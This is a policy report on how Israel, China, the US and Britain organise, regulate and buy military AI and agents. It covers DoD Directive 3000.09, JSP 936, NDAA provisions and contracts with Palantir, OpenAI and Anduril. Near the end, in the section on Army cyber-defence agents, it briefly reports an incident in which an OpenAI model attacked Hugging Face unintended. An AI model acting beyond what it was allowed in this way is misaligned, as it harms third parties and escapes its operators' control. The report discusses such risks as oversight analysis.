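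Israel's defence ministry opened its AI and Autonomy Administration on 31 December 2024. The administration belongs to the ministry's research and development directorate and works for every branch of the military. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025) describes an effort to bring together army technologists, academics, large defence firms and start-ups. Eyal Zamir, then the ministry's director general, called the new body the first new administration in over two decades. The announcement does not include a budget, staff numbers or any role for the administration in checking safety.

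The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which Zamir now leads, have been building their own AI organisations. The IDF's communications and cyber directorate created an AI division called Bina and gave it most of the existing units that work on AI, according to Ynet's *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*. Fabian reports in *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* that the wider reorganisation is complete. The directorate's commander told The Jerusalem Post that another unit, Alumot, is meant to bring AI tools to front-line troops.

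In September 2026 Zamir also announced an IDF branch for unmanned systems and AI. According to Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*, the branch will oversee robots on land, at sea and in the air, and he expected to inaugurate it by early December. The army is also setting up a robotics brigade, according to Ben Kimon's *Israel unveils new IDF 'Space Force' to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (2026).

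Press accounts differ on whether the new branch exists yet. The Yeshiva World's *IDF Chief Unveils New Branch For Artificial Intelligence And Unmanned Systems* described it on 2 November as already set up. A month later, a Sky News Arabia (2026) report on Israel's planned space command mentioned continuing efforts to create the AI branch, which suggests that it was still forming.

Israel has used military AI and robots more widely in war than Britain or France, but it is hard to credit the reorganisation for that, because Israel was already using drones and ground robots in the war before the ministry's administration opened. Calcalist reported that Yaron Sarig, who heads the administration, said in December 2025 that tens of thousands of autonomous systems had been deployed. To show what the administration added, Israel would need to publish how many systems the administration developed,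 or how much sooner it got them to the troops.

### China: a new force for the networks

China's reorganisation dealt with the networks that AI depends on. At the end of 2015 it created the Strategic Support Force, which brought together much of the military's work on space, cyber operations, electronic warfare and communications. On 19 April 2024 China dissolved it and replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. All three arms answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the body led by Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces.

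The Information Support Force runs and protects the Chinese military's information networks. An AI system that combines radar, satellite and ship reports needs those networks to carry data between services that might otherwise not share it. Because the force sits directly under the top command, one commander is responsible for the connections, with one fewer headquarters between that commander and Xi. The 2024 reorganisation also separated network operators from the space and cyber specialists who had worked in the same force, so they now need to coordinate across three organisations.

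Chinese officials presented the reorganisation announced in April 2024 as modernisation and did not explain publicly what was wrong with the force it replaced. Some outside analysts suspect that Xi wanted tighter control, or that the old force had not integrated its parts. The new structure is consistent with both explanations. The Information Support Force has a commander and took part in the Beijing parade of September 2025, but this shows little about how well data moves between units. The reorganisation did not create an AI purchasing office, so published tenders are better evidence of who buys AI in China.

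### The designs side by side

The table includes the United States for comparison. Its last column separates changes with published results from those that have only produced new organisations or agreements.

| Country | Who leads | Build or buy | Suppliers | Who checks safety | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A central AI office; the services buy through portfolio executives | Mostly buys commercial products | Mainly American | The services oversee most testing; a separate director reports on some programmes | New posts and rules in force |
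| Britain | Split between the armaments director and the chief of the defence staff | Mostly buys, with some in-house development | British firms preferred; American frontier models wanted | DAIC tests models; an ethics panel advises; an outside institute may help | 20,000 users of AI tools; agents in trials |
| France | One agency under the minister | Both | Mistral for models | AMIAD oversees its supplier; an ethics committee advises | Agency and framework agreement in place |
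| Israel | A ministry administration alongside several army bodies | Both, with industry and start-ups | Mainly Israeli developers, with some foreign cloud services | No checking role in the administration's founding announcement | Wide use of robots, much of it older than the reform; new army branch still forming |
| China | The Information Support Force for networks; no AI office announced with it | Not settled by the 2024 change | Mainly Chinese | No checking role announced | New force in place; performance unknown |

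A central office can negotiate with a supplier once and share expensive computing, while an armed service knows which tasks are worth automating. Each country in the table has tried to get both advantages. France relies most on its central office. Israel gives its army more technical staff of its own, which creates a risk that the ministry and the army will both develop the same thing.

None of the four countries leaves the checking of AI entirely to people outside the organisations that want to use it. Britain would come closest if its plans with the AI Security Institute led to a mandatory test. Outside testing matters most for software that recommends targets.

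### Should a country control its own models?

Britain's leaders want to buy from British companies and have access to the best American models. In their June 2026 letter, they promised to avoid supplier lock-in, make procurement easier for "sovereign" small firms, and work with the US government on access to American companies' frontier models.

The main argument for national control is that a foreign supplier can stop providing a service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. To a military planner, the case shows that a foreign company can decide which operations its software will support, and a foreign government may be able to do the same through export rules.

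Supporters also make an economic case. John Healey, who signed the June letter as defence secretary and has since become chancellor, said that every pound of defence investment "must work twice", once for the forces and once for British business. He was speaking about a £180 million scheme, described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), that makes the government an early customer for British AI firms. The firms keep the intellectual property they create, which makes the contracts more attractive but also means that a foreign buyer could later acquire both the company and the technology unless ministers block the sale.

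One argument against refusing foreign models is that a force may give its staff a weaker tool than its allies or enemies have. Another is that it has fewer companies to choose from, so a policy meant to prevent dependence on an American supplier can create dependence on a local one. If France insisted on a large French-made model, it would have few alternatives to Mistral when the three-year agreement ended.

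Full national control is also difficult because an AI system has so many parts. France chose a partnership between Orange, a French company, and the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise for its military supercomputer, Asgard. Britain's scheme includes a £2 million contract with Doubleword to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on British infrastructure. The government would control where such a model runs, and the original developer could not switch it off. But if the model came from abroad, British staff would still have to test it for weaknesses left by its training.

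National control therefore matters most for systems that a force cannot do without and cannot replace quickly. Clerks can go back to filling in forms if an office agent stops working for a week, but a headquarters cannot go a week without its planning software during a battle. For many other uses, being able to change supplier may be enough, and Britain has begun paying for software that lets it swap one company's model for another's. After each swap, though, users would face the same choice as the supply chief in the spare-parts example.

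## What written policies require before autonomous software is used

The United States, Britain and NATO all have written policies on military AI, but the policies cover different things. NATO has a short list of principles. The main American policy governs weapons, while the British one governs most AI that the defence ministry develops or buys, from personnel software to target recognition. The same planning agent could therefore need a formal ethical risk assessment in the British Army but fall outside the Pentagon's weapons directive.

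### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The version in force still appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treats it as the existing rule, and members of Congress proposed changes to it during 2026.

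The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a system still counts as autonomous if a person monitors it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected ones and determine when to fire, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

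An operator who chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific group, but one who chooses only a model of tank has selected a class. A weapon that searches for that model on its own therefore counts as autonomous.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", set a minimum time for a decision or require a person to approve each shot, so two programmes can comply with very different amounts of human control. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while the planners of a strike may have days.

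The armed services must also test both kinds of weapon under realistic conditions, complete a legal review, certify that operators are trained, and give them clear procedures for switching functions off. When the software changes after its first operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will operate within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or ask for input if it can't. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as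 fielding, so a service cannot avoid the second review by buying through an other transaction agreement.

A weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Replacing its AI model could therefore require another review, though people may disagree about whether the change is substantial. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Emil Michael, one of the officials who must approve development, also runs the board created to remove delays.

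Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but not from the other duties:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so most office and planning agents fall outside it. It also excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that attacks an enemy's network. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, also apply to AI outside weapons. For example, they require that AI be traceable and that staff be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they do not name an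 official who must approve an agent.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's main policy on defence AI is Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers target recognition, planning aids, logistics planning and language models used in personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. The policy would probably cover the spare-parts agent in the earlier example.

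A project team must assess the ethical risks at the outset and again after any change that alters them. The risk rating determines who approves the project. Approval for minor and moderate risks stays within the part of the ministry running the project. Major and severe risks go to defence-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

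Teams rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended, and that rating determines how senior the person approving the project must be. A team that counts human review as a safeguard can therefore get a lower rating, and a less senior approver, before anyone has shown that the reviewers catch mistakes.

Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all have done so, according to UK Defence Journal. Each organisation's board must send the second permanent under-secretary a statement of ethical assurance every year. For each agreed use, staff must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. If the AI comes from abroad, as the American frontier models the ministry wants would, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

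The policy's general standard is "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase. Some of its most useful advice is optional. Staff must label a covered digital system as AI-based, but the policy only recommends identifying other sources that an operator could use to check the AI's advice.

The Ministry of Defence calls the publication an "aiming point or ideal end state" and lets teams adapt requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess the added risk. *Supporting Resources*, a guide for defence AI projects, says the toolkit for rating risks is in a second part that is not public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a severe risk but not how a team rates a risk as severe.

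NATO's members agreed six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch a system off. The principles contain no risk levels or approval procedure, so each country has to set its own. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence reported that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could let inspectors test systems against the principles, and might let one ally rely on another's checks.

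### What Congress has required

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Its main AI provisions are part of its title on cyberspace, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes, and several of them concern security:

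- Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a policy on AI security and governance, as GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* explains.
- Section 1513 requires a framework for the security terms that the Pentagon sets when it buys AI.
- Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- Section 1535 creates a committee to prepare for more advanced AI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it.

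LawAI, which analyses AI law, also highlights a framework for assessing and overseeing models and a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons. These sections mainly require the Pentagon to write policies and set up bodies. None of them specifies which of an agent's actions a person must approve.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 act went further. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

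The Senate committee also wanted to write the existing senior review into law, which would stop a defence secretary from abolishing it by memorandum. It assigned much of the checking to the director of operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee drafted one section on deploying AI models quickly and another on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

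On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the House and Senate versions of the defence bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The bill was not yet law, and the Senate committee's rules on human control will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted version contains them.

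### Buying "truth-seeking" models

Some purchasing rules concern what a model writes. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent buyers guidance on carrying out a 2025 presidential order about language models. Under the order, "truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

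Compliance is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. A contracting officer would check compliance mainly by reviewing documents, using three templates. The unit that needs the model uses the first to choose how much the supplier must disclose. The second tells bidders which documents to provide, and the third supplies contract terms. The officer must then judge whether there is enough information to decide if the model complies. A reseller may know much less than the developer about how the model was trained, and the guidance allows for the amount of information to vary.

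An officer who wanted more than documents could ask technical staff to test the model on a mix of questions with known answers and questions that the evidence cannot settle. This would be a reasonable check of truthfulness, but neutrality is harder to verify because the rule depends partly on what the developer intended. Neither check would reveal much about how an agent acts, since a model can answer every test question correctly and still order the wrong part.

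### An invented case: ranking possible targets

Suppose an intelligence unit buys an agent built on a language model. The agent reads drone reports and intercepted messages and ranks 80 possible targets an hour. An analyst reviews the list and passes some of the targets to a commander, who decides whether to strike.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Who signs | What is left to discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
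| Directive 3000.09 | Only if the agent is part of a weapon system | No senior review while an operator selects the targets | Whether it is part of a weapon; what level of judgment is "appropriate" |
| October 2026 guidance | Yes, for a US purchase of a language model | The contracting officer | Which documents are enough |
| US authorisation to operate | Yes, on a Pentagon network | The authorising official | How much security risk to accept |
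| JSP 936 | Yes, for a British unit | Depends on the risk rating | The rating, and how far to adapt the requirements |
| NATO principles | Yes, for members | No named official | How to apply them |

If the American unit's agent is part of a weapon system, pointing out possible targets makes that system semi-autonomous. The service must then test it, train the operators and complete a legal review. It should also document why the senior review does not apply. If the agent is separate headquarters software, the directive does not apply, even though its list of targets could lead to the same strike. If the unit connected the agent to an armed drone that attacked the top-ranked target unless somebody objected, the system would be autonomous and would normally need both senior approvals.

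An analyst who receives 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, and none of these rules sets a minimum review time. An analyst who accepts the first ten targets without opening the evidence has arguably still "selected" them. A lawyer could argue that this falls short of appropriate human judgment, but could not cite a minimum time in the directive.

A British team would have to assess the agent even if it were separate from any weapon. The team would also have to decide whether software that only advises counts as "AI in kinetic effects", a category that gets special attention. If the team rated the risk as moderate because the analyst checks every target, the project could stay within its own part of the ministry.

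### Do agents need rules of their own?

One view is that the existing rules are enough. A Pentagon official quoted by DoD ManTech in 2023 described the new version of the directive as "a clarification, not a major change", and the department's leaders considered the 2012 policy fundamentally sound. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the review process without adding major limits. Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions and keeping the basic approach in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

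There is a good practical argument for this view. The directive regulates decisions to use force, so the Pentagon does not have to rewrite it for each new kind of software. A commander who acts on an agent's advice must still follow the law of war. And three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not seriously examine every planning aid.

*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, called for safeguards in the 2027 act. The case for them is strongest for agents that influence the use of force without formally selecting a target. The ranking agent, for example, determines what the analyst sees first, and perhaps what the analyst never reaches. A new law would not necessarily cover such agents. One Senate bill, S. 4656, defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the directive, and a rule based only on that definition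 would still leave out the ranking agent.

Office agents have less need for a new approval procedure, because access rights and spending limits can contain many of their mistakes. For agents that recommend targets, the Pentagon could adopt Britain's practice of assessing software by how people use it, even when it is not part of a weapon. It could also apply the Senate committee's record-keeping requirement to these agents. After a mistaken strike, an investigator could then see which targets the agent ranked highest, what evidence it used and how long the analyst spent on each target.

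## What contracts show about how agents are bought and priced

The contract mostly determines what an agent costs to run and how hard it is to replace, while policies determine who has to approve it. Since mid-2025 the Pentagon has bought AI models through prototype agreements with their developers. It has also signed much larger enterprise agreements for the office, data and command software that agents work with. The largest agreement has an announced value of $20 billion, but most of the announced values are limits on future spending.

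### Prototype agreements with four AI companies

The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) made other transaction agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. CDAO (2025) described their purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", meaning tasks carried out by AI agents.

The office committed about $8 million at the time of the awards, far less than $800 million. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) show that it obligated $1,999,998 to each company. (The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC where one would expect xAI.) Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the rest depended on options the office might never use.

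HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial website's copy of the procurement record, shows that by 31 March 2026 OpenAI's agreement had gained a year in length and one dollar in value. Its maximum in the database was $1,999,999. The extra year made less clear the contrast that Breaking Defense (2025) had drawn between the original one-year schedule and other Pentagon technology contracts that spread a huge headline figure over many years.

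A smaller agreement had committed more money to OpenAI. US Cyber Command hired the company in October 2025 for "AI platform training", with a maximum of $3.5 million, and HigherGov lists the whole amount as obligated. The Pentagon may also have paid OpenAI through resellers or other contracts, so these records do not give the company's total military income. They do show that the first agreement's $200 million was not the amount spent under it.

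Through a lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the four agreements and their amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The services covered include forecasting the risks of the companies' own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the case for this was dubious. A developer knows more than anyone else about its next model, but it also wants to sell that model. The Pentagon could reasonably use such a forecast as a list of problems for someone other than the developer to test.

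### Enterprise agreements

On 31 July 2025 the Army replaced 75 contracts for Palantir's data software with a single agreement. Palantir had been the main contractor on 15 of them. The Army and other parts of the Pentagon may order products under the agreement for up to ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) described its $10 billion value as a maximum, not a commitment. Danielle Moyer, who heads the Army's contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, told Breaking Defense that the Army had to pay only a guaranteed minimum, which she did not disclose (*Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal*, 2025). Units choose individual products from a price list, so they no longer have to buy packages that include tools they will not use.

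The Army's 26 January 2026 contract with Salesforce has more to do with agents. Salesforce (2026) advertises it as the foundation of an "Agentic Enterprise", but mostly describes software for personnel records, recruiting and data, which agents could use later. The company also describes one agent project in progress, in which the Army's Human Resources Command is giving 3,000 staff an AI support agent and plans a self-service version for 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and relatives.

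The Air Force has since placed a $72 million order under the same contract, according to Salesforce. That is 1.3 percent of the $5.6 billion ceiling. The order is mainly for licences but also includes pilot access to the company's tools for building agents.

In March 2026 the Army combined more than 120 separate purchases from Anduril, which makes drones and command software, into one contract covering software, equipment and computing (U.S. Army, 2026). Agreements for Microsoft and Oracle products followed. The Pentagon awarded the Microsoft agreement to the reseller Dell for office software, cloud subscriptions and licences (Department of War, *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). It made the other agreement directly with Oracle, for software that runs on the department's own computers (Department of War, *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement*, 2026).

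Neither the Microsoft nor the Oracle agreement is specifically for agents. But an office agent needs access to email, documents and databases, and the companies that supply those are well placed to sell the agent too.

| Supplier | Date | Ceiling or stated value | Length | Money known to be committed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | One year, extended to two | $2.0 million by March 2026 | HigherGov |
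| Anthropic, Google, xAI | 14 July 2025 | $200 million each | About one year in the notices | $2.0 million each at award | Department of War |
| Palantir | 31 July 2025 | $10 billion | Up to ten years | An undisclosed minimum | Breaking Defense |
| Salesforce | 26 January 2026 | $5.6 billion | Five years, plus an optional five | No total given; one order of $72 million | Salesforce |
| Anduril | 13 March 2026 | $20 billion | Five years, plus an optional five | Not given | U.S. Army |
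| Microsoft products, through Dell | 28 May 2026 | About $9.7 billion | Five years | Not given | Department of War |
| Oracle | 23 July 2026 | Nearly $7 billion | Five years, plus an optional five | Not given | Department of War |

### Why a ceiling misleads

A high ceiling is useful because officials can place orders up to that amount without negotiating a new contract, and Moyer said the Army wanted room for growth. But the ceiling is easily mistaken for spending. OrangeSlices' *US Army cuts out middle man, inks $10B Enterprise Service Agreement* (2025) reprints the official notice of the Palantir award, which lists "the amount of this action" as $10,000,000,000. Anyone adding up such notices would count the full $10 billion, although the Army had promised only the minimum at the time of the award.

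The ceiling is also a poor measure of new spending, because some orders under the Palantir and Anduril agreements will replace purchases the Army would have made under the old contracts.

Ten counter-drone contracts from September 2026 have a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion, but the military had obligated only $50 million when it announced them, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*. That is 1.2 percent of the ceiling. Officials called it less than one percent, which is correct only as a share of the $7 billion that the task force in charge hopes to reach. The rest of the money depends on Congress, which had not passed a 2027 budget and had extended the previous year's funding until mid-December.

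Even so, a ceiling can affect companies before the government spends the money. Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, who directs the task force, said a large contract lets suppliers raise capital and build inventory because they can reasonably expect orders. If Congress then withholds the money, the suppliers and their investors bear much of the loss.

### Paying by user, by use or by result

A price per user is easy to budget for, because a unit knows how many people it has. It suits chatbots, since a person can type only so many questions in a day. An agent can work all night, so a supplier that charged a low fixed price would lose money on heavy users. Suppliers therefore often charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The number of tokens is a rough measure of the computing a model has used.

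The US government's deal with OpenAI has moved in this direction. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, obtained ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the next agreement, due to start in October 2026, which waives a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. The agreement will last 27 months and requires no minimum order. A purchasing official quoted by GSA said the first deals let agencies try AI before committing to a long purchase, and that paying by use was the next step.

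Other suppliers may follow, since the government's agreements for Anthropic's and Google's models were due to expire that September (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). A trial price of $1 gives an agency little idea of what it will pay once its staff rely on the product.

The Army pays for a shared AI workspace, run by the company Ask Sage, through what the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* calls a "token-based subscription". In May 2026 the Army's chief information officer offered staff unlimited tokens. By mid-June they had used up the pool and the Army had to bring back limits, according to an internal email obtained by Wired and quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. The email included no promise that the pool would be renewed after 1 October, the start of the next budget year. Hale (2026), in *US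 Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*, also reports that troops used up their allowances faster than expected.

A force can instead pay for results, such as each personnel query that an agent resolves. The supplier then bears the cost of wasted tokens. But the two sides have to agree on what "resolved" means, because a soldier who gives up and phones a clerk may look the same in the data as one who got an answer.

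The Pentagon is trying a contract in which the supplier takes a share of the savings. In September 2026 its AI office announced an agreement worth up to $100 million in the first year with Red Cell Partners, a firm that founds and funds technology companies. Red Cell pays the initial costs, and its companies earn money only if they can prove they saved the department money, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*. The firm's hypothetical example is an auditing agent that would let the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts.

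Paying the supplier a share of the savings protects the Pentagon from paying for software that achieves nothing, but savings are hard to measure. In a hypothetical example, an agent replaces a $10 million consulting contract and the supplier receives 20 percent of the saving. If military staff spend $3 million worth of time checking the agent's audits, the real saving is $7 million and the supplier should get $1.4 million, not $2 million. The supplier earns more if the calculation leaves out the cost of checking, and may also earn more if staff skip the checks. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department would judge the pilot on mission outcomes as well as cost, which would help if it measured the quality of the work before and after introducing the agent.

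### A token bill for 10,000 agents

A small cost per run can add up to a large bill when a force runs many agents. In an example with invented figures, a force has 10,000 agents, each agent completes 200 runs a day, and each run uses 50,000 tokens at $2 per million. Each run costs $0.10, and the force spends $200,000 a day.

10,000 agents × 200 runs × 50,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens a day

100,000 million tokens × $2 = $200,000 a day

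At ten cents a run, the agents cost $73 million a year, or $200,000 a day. OpenAI normally charges government users $15 a month each, so licences for 10,000 people would cost $150,000 a month, less than the agents cost in a day.

The number of tokens per run is the hardest figure to predict. An agent usually sends the model the whole record of the task at every step, so the model processes the early parts repeatedly. If a task starts with 500 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000, the model processes 50,000 tokens in ten steps and 200,000 in twenty, so doubling the steps quadruples the cost. Suppliers may charge less for repeated text, but an agent that gets stuck and keeps trying can still use up a budget quickly.

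Supervision can cost much more than the tokens. These agents complete two million runs a day. If a clerk took two minutes to check each one, the force would need more than 8,300 clerks working eight hours a day. At $50 an hour, they would cost about $3.3 million a day, over sixteen times the token bill. Checking one run in a hundred would take about 83 clerks and cost about $33,000 a day. A force that budgets only for tokens will probably have to let its agents do most of their work without prior approval, regardless of its policy.

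A cap on tokens can also restrain an agent, much as the $500 limit on orders did in the spare-parts example. This is sensible for an agent that files forms, but it could be dangerous if an agent reaches the cap while blocking an attack on a network.

### What the Army asks of cyber-defence agents

Project Griffin, an Army pilot, has to deal with both cost and speed. The Army wants agents that read the data from its network sensors and respond to hackers faster than human analysts can. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said they would act alongside a human operator, and perhaps on their own in future. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes the Army's request to companies, which includes these requirements:

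- The agents must tell real threats from false alarms and keep a complete, automatic record of every action.
- Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before it takes each level of response.
- A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds.
- An "undo" function must reverse the commands that agents have sent to security software.
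- The system must use open standards for its connections to other programs.

These are much more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". A tester could press the kill switch and time how long the agent takes to stop. But the switch could not stop actions the agent had already taken, and undoing a command does not always undo its effects. If an agent wrongly disconnected a supply depot's computers, the Army could reconnect them but could not recover the lost hours.

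Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned companies against offering a cheap pilot that becomes expensive in full use, and asked how they would keep token costs down. One way is to use the model less. If sensors raised a million alerts a day and an agent used 50,000 tokens on each, the bill at the invented price above would be $100,000 a day. If ordinary software first dismissed 95 percent of the alerts, the bill would fall to $5,000, but the agent would never check the dismissed alerts for attacks. A hacker might also trigger false alarms to run up the bill or use up the agents' allowance.

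Sok also worried that the agents themselves would give attackers a new way in. He called a recent incident, in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, a "reality check". The published requirements show that the Army has thought about these dangers, but only tests of a working system can show whether any supplier can meet those requirements.

### Supplier lock-in and its remedies

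Moyer said that the Army could stop buying from Palantir "without any repercussions" if a competitor offered a better deal. That may be true of the contract, but a unit that has used a product for five years has stored its data there, connected other programs to it and trained its staff on it. An agent makes switching harder still, because staff adjust its instructions to how one model behaves and the authorising official has accepted the risks of one particular system. The savings from a competitor's lower price would have to cover the cost of redoing all this.

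Open interfaces, like those the Army wants for Project Griffin, are published rules for how programs exchange data. They reduce the cost of reconnecting other programs because a new supplier does not need the old one's permission or help. Jacob Green used an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, to build an Army prototype that made procurement law searchable. Green explains that any agent software that follows the standard can use his collection.

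A buyer also needs data rights that let it take its records away in a usable format. With agents, these records should include the instructions, the logs and the corrections that staff have made. Without them, the unit would have to teach the next supplier what it had already taught the first.

A force can also pay for software that keeps the models interchangeable. On 2 December 2026 Britain announced a £3.1 million contract with the defence technology company Arondite for Sovereign Harness. The software will let the forces swap models from many suppliers without replacing the systems underneath, according to the Cabinet Office. Sovereign Harness extends Cobalt, an Arondite product that the Royal Navy, the Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use to coordinate missions.

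This should put pressure on model developers to keep their prices down. It also makes the forces more dependent on Arondite, which keeps the intellectual property it creates. That trade may be worthwhile if it is easier to find another company that can connect models than one that can train them. Britain would still need the right to export its data from Cobalt and a way to replace Cobalt.

### Do large agreements save money?

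The Army justifies enterprise agreements by saying that it was buying the same products many times at different prices. By March 2026 it had merged 118 contracts into 14, which it estimated could save up to $5.3 billion over their lifetime, according to *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026), an article from its contracting command. Some of the saving comes from buying directly, which avoids intermediaries' fees. The Pentagon expects to save at least $441 million on the Oracle agreement, or about 6 percent of its maximum value.

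These savings figures are forecasts by the organisations that signed the agreements, and the announcements do not include the prices used for comparison. A discount from a high list price may save nothing compared with what a competitor would have charged. The Army probably saved staff time by not negotiating the same terms dozens of times, but the billions in savings are much less certain.

The effect on competition depends on what happens after the first agreement. The Army says that orders outside the work it originally merged are open to competition, although Lynch also mentions orders that officials can justify giving to one supplier. The Army also says Anduril's contract will not replace competition for future programmes. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) reports that Palantir's agreement came four months after the Army cancelled plans for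 another software contract worth $10 billion.

Discounts can discourage competition even when the rules allow it. The Anduril contract includes extra discounts that depend on how much the government spends in a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supplier takes 20 percent off everything if the Army buys products with list prices totaling at least $100 million, and 15 percent if it buys less. The Army buys $100 million worth and pays $80 million. A rival offers to replace $10 million worth of these products for $7.5 million, less than the $8 million the Army pays for them now. If the Army accepts, its discount on the other $90 million worth falls to 15 percent, and it pays $76.5 million for those products. Its total bill rises to $84 million, so a careful official would reject the rival's offer.

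The Army's agreements would be easier to defend if it published the discount thresholds and the share of later orders it opened to competition. The counter-drone awards instead put ten companies under contract from the start, so officials can move an order from one to another without a new agreement, though each company may offer a smaller discount.

### Building software in-house

The Pentagon could avoid much of this if it wrote most of its own applications with AI tools, as Green recommends. The government would own the code and could change it without waiting for a supplier. His main evidence is his procurement-law prototype, which cost about $1,700 in model fees. He estimates that a contractor would have cost $840,000 for the same work. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the contractor would have cost $84,000.

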